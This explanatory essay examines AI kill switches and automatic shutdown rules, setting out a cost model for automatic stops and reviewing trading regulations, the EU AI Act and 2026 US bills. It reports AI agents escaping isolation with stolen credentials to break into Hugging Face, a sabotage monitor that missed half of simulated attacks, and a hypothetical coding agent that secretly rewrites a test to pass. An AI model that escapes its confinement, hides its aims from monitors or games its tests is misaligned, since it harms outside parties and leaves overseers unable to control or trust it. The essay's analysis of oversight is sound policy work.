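Before its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare let only a handful of people use its emergency access, and they could reach only some of the tools. Cloudflare then widened that access, ran exercises for small teams, and held the drill of 7 April 2026 with more than 200 employees. A separate team practised telling customers what was happening, which spares the engineers that job during an outage. The company has not published how long people took to get in or how many failed. Those numbers would be more useful than the attendance because an operator could use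 them directly in the harm model.

### A rule for automatic stops

Suppose an alarm is real with probability p. A real fault does H dollars of harm a minute, and a person would take T minutes longer than a machine to stop it. A false stop costs F dollars. Waiting for the person then costs p × H × T on average, and stopping automatically costs (1 − p) × F. The machine should stop without asking when

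p × H × T > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + H × T)

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. If a person would have taken ten minutes longer than a machine to stop trading, the delay would have added about $100 million to the loss. If a false stop would have cost $1 million, the threshold for an automatic stop is a 1/101, or about 1%, chance that the alarm is real, so an automatic stop would have been the better choice even if 98 alarms in 100 were false.

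| Harm per minute (H) | Extra time for a person (T) | Cost of a false stop (F) | Stop automatically if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 minutes | $1 million | 1% |
| $10 million | 1 minute | $1 million | 9% |
| $10 million | 10 minutes | $100 million | 50% |
| $10,000 | 10 minutes | $1 million | 91% |

In the first row, the broker can accept up to 100 false stops for each real fault, or ten a year if a real fault occurs once in ten years.

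The rule also shows why the students' strategy was bad. If a quarter of alarms are real and the costs are those in the first row, stopping for every alarm costs an average of $750,000 per alarm. Stopping for a random quarter of them raises the average to about $19 million, because most of the real faults keep running. Whatever the costs are, an operator who can't tell real alarms from false ones should respond to all of them or none.

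This calculation assumes that the stop works and that the system is safe once stopped. For an aircraft, F would include lives, and no value of p would justify cutting the engines. The calculation is also limited to two choices, though a partial measure may be better than either. A broker could block new orders above a certain size, which costs little if the alarm is false and prevents most of the harm if it is real.

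The value of p is hard to know for unanticipated states. An operator can count how often past alarms were real, but these states have no record and may not set off an alarm at all. Repeated false stops may also lead someone to raise the limit or switch the monitor off. An attacker who learns what triggers the stop can use it to shut the system down, which raises F and lowers p.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a fault costs the firm $1 million a minute and other people $9 million a minute, while a false stop costs $10 million, all paid by the firm. With T at ten minutes, a firm that counts only its own losses will wait for a person unless p is above 50%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop automatically whenever p was above about 9%. So if an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, the firm will wait even though stopping would reduce the total expected loss.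 This gap is the strongest economic reason for the law to require automatic limits in some industries.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI chose a compromise between human and machine control after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

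At Knight, the router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. Under OpenAI's rule, responders who are still uncertain after half an hour have to stop the system. The rule also gives them the authority to stop it without finding a manager or justifying the pause.

Whether a 30-minute wait is sensible depends on the harm that can occur in it. Waiting saves the cost of a false stop only when the responders recognise the false alarm in time. If they recognise a share c of them, and take the full 30 minutes over a real alarm, waiting is better than stopping at once when

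c × (1 − p) × F > 30 × p × H

If c is 90%, an agent does $1,000 of harm a minute and a needless pause costs $100,000, waiting is better unless the alarm is more than 75% likely to be real. At Knight's rate of loss, with a needless pause costing $1 million, waiting is better only if the alarm is less than 0.3% likely to be real. The dollar figures are invented, and OpenAI has not said how it chose 30 minutes. An agent that can move money or break into a computer within seconds is closer to Knight's case. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

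OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, half an hour would have been short enough. But the company made that estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

The rule is useless if no alarm sounds. Axios reports that Anthropic, which focuses more on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how well the monitor would do on ordinary misbehaviour. METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously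 unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. If the monitor misses an attack, T is the time until somebody notices the damage.

### What trading rules already require

Trading firms have had legal duties of this kind for more than a decade. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it leaves if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or appears to be a mistake. The broker, not its customer, must normally have direct and exclusive control of these controls. The rule, which Knight broke, requires the blocking to be automatic and does not mention a kill switch. Automatic blocking avoids the wait for a person, but it works only if someone has connected the limits to the right system.

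The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 calls "kill functionality". It must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or customer each order came from, so that it can cancel only the relevant orders. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.

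In the harm model's terms, the regulation limits the time to detect a fault to five seconds but sets no similar limit on the time to decide. The switch also cancels only unfilled orders, so it would have done little about Knight's four million completed trades unless someone had used it in the first minutes.

Exchanges and regulators can also act if the trading firm doesn't. Under a companion regulation, an EU exchange must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member.

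The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, states in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA lists changes to "kill switch logic", alert triggers and risk thresholds among those that should make a firm consider retesting. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. Cloudflare's December outage, in which the kill switch was applied to a type of rule it had never been used to stop, is a good reason to include the switch in those tests.

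ESMA also says that a firm that buys its algorithms from a supplier should have a contract that lets it suspend or end the trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. The firm is still responsible for complying with the rules, even if it did not write the software. A company that rents an AI agent should want the same right, because the supplier's support line may be busy when other customers are trying to stop the same model.

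A firm can't avoid these rules by having a person approve each order. ESMA still counts the trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, the quantity or the timing. This is stricter than the usual distinction between systems that act alone and systems that ask for approval. It makes sense for fast markets, where the person approving an order has little time to check it.

The briefing is not binding, and the advice on retesting is only good practice. The briefing followed a 2024 review of how firms block bad orders, which ESMA began after a sudden market fall in the Nordic countries in 2022. The review found that most firms had such controls, but that firms often ran them differently and not always robustly.

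### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act extends a similar duty to high-risk AI systems, which include systems used for hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

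The wording deals with two of the problems above by requiring a safe state as well as a halt and by giving someone clear authority. But it sets no time limit for the stop, and Article 14 does not require drills, so a company could comply on paper with a button that nobody has pressed since the system was installed.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A European bank must already be able to cancel its trading program's orders at once, but Article 14 does not yet oblige the maker of its credit-scoring system to provide a stop button.

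### The American proposals of 2026

The Hugging Face attack led members of Congress to propose several laws. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The details below come from a print of the bill dated 13 July.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies only if the company offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down.

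The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the company to take any of these steps once a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following would count:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
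- the system conceals what it can do, intends or is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order has to be proportionate. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed, which officials then check. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

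Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine with about 15% of its revenue and keep running. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

The sponsors describe the power more broadly than the text does. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's press release for the bill, refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred. That requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because the last item on the list sets no minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that secretly rewrites a test so its own program passes is pursuing an unintended goal, and only the requirement that the response be proportionate would prevent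 a drastic one.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* suggests that the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an evaluation, might not have triggered the law it inspired. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which an attack on another company's computers has clearly left. But it does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. Congress could settle the matter by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

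Other proposals differ on who decides:

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | a covered incident has occurred | the largest commercial AI systems |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | that company's AI development |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the company itself | the company's own judgement | advanced AI models sold in the United States |
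| Stop Rogue AI Act | nobody | none | nothing directly; a federal agency would write guidelines on controlling agents |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, introduced in July, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September but had not formally introduced a week later. The second bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These measures are less drastic than a shutdown order, but an operator needs to know an agent is there before it can stop it.

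None of these had become law by the latest reports. In late October 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee and had not been voted on, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. It had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the bill was still pending but would need a slower procedure (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills before them to advance.

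### Should a government hold the switch?

The main argument for the AI Kill Switch Act is that somebody should settle the procedure in advance. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. He objects that the government now has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with global effects. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models about a month before he introduced the bill. A government that wants to stop a model will probably find some power to do it, and a law written for the purpose can at least require a proportionate response, a record and an appeal.

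Giving the state the power to stop a system also addresses a conflict of interest. A company that would lose customers by pausing its best model has a reason to believe that an alarm is false. An official does not bear that loss, but may have other reasons to act or not to act. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide. Any administration could use the power against a company it dislikes. Court review is a partial safeguard, but it is slow for a company whose product has been switched off.

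Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the switch with the company. It would ensure that a stop is possible, but would not help if the company is unwilling to use it. Paul objected to the breadth of the duty. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because a study would cause delay. Lieu and Moran's bill largely addresses Paul's concern through its thresholds of $100 million and $500 million. A small medical program would meet neither, although a large model that many such programs rely on could meet both.

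That dependence is the most serious practical difficulty. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses would lose a service they need when the government shuts down a model. A hospital or power company could suffer the same loss. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, but not when issuing an order. The company must notify its users, but not necessarily before the model stops. If the order is a mistake, the system could stay off for a week before the Secretary has to answer the company's request.

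The bill's better idea is to let the Department write rules requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This would lower F, the harm from a false stop, and so make an early stop easier to justify. An earlier version helps only if it does not have the same fault and customers' programs still work with it.

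Another view is that operators should put most of their effort into limiting what a system can do, through narrow permissions and isolation from other networks. This reduces H in the rule for automatic stops. If an agent's key to a bank account allows payments of no more than $10,000 a day, a wrong payment program can't cost $10 million a minute, however long people take to notice. Permissions also work before anyone has recognised a fault, which no stop can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre connects the two approaches in its August 2026 advice, because cutting an agent's network access is a way of both stopping and confining it.

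Narrow permissions are the better first investment for most companies, because they are cheap and do not depend on a good alarm. But somebody still has to halt the system if those limits fail. The agents that reached Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and they got out using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

A government order would be too slow for a fast fault. The Secretary has to learn of the incident, determine what happened, consult two other officials and reach the company. Even if that took only an hour, a fault that lost money at the rate Knight's did would have done $600 million of harm. An automatic limit has to deal with the first seconds, and the operator's staff with the first minutes or hours. A state order is useful mainly when the danger lasts for days and the company has failed or refused to act.

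It also reaches only systems that the company still controls, so a developer can't switch off copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, that would put the stop in the hardware instead. Advanced AI chips would work only with a valid licence, which would act as a dead-man's control because a model would lose its computing power when the licence lapsed. The institute acknowledges that present versions would need protection against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Every data centre would also depend on the licensing service, as Amazon's servers did on their leases.

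Whoever can trigger the stop needs a realistic estimate of how much disruption it would cause, and the customers are best placed to supply one. A hospital that works without its AI model for an hour each quarter, on a day it chooses, will find out which tasks stop, which staff can still do them by hand and how long the backlog takes to clear. If it can get through the hour without harm to patients, a false stop is much less disruptive than people feared. Otherwise, the hospital has a problem that any ordinary outage would also expose.
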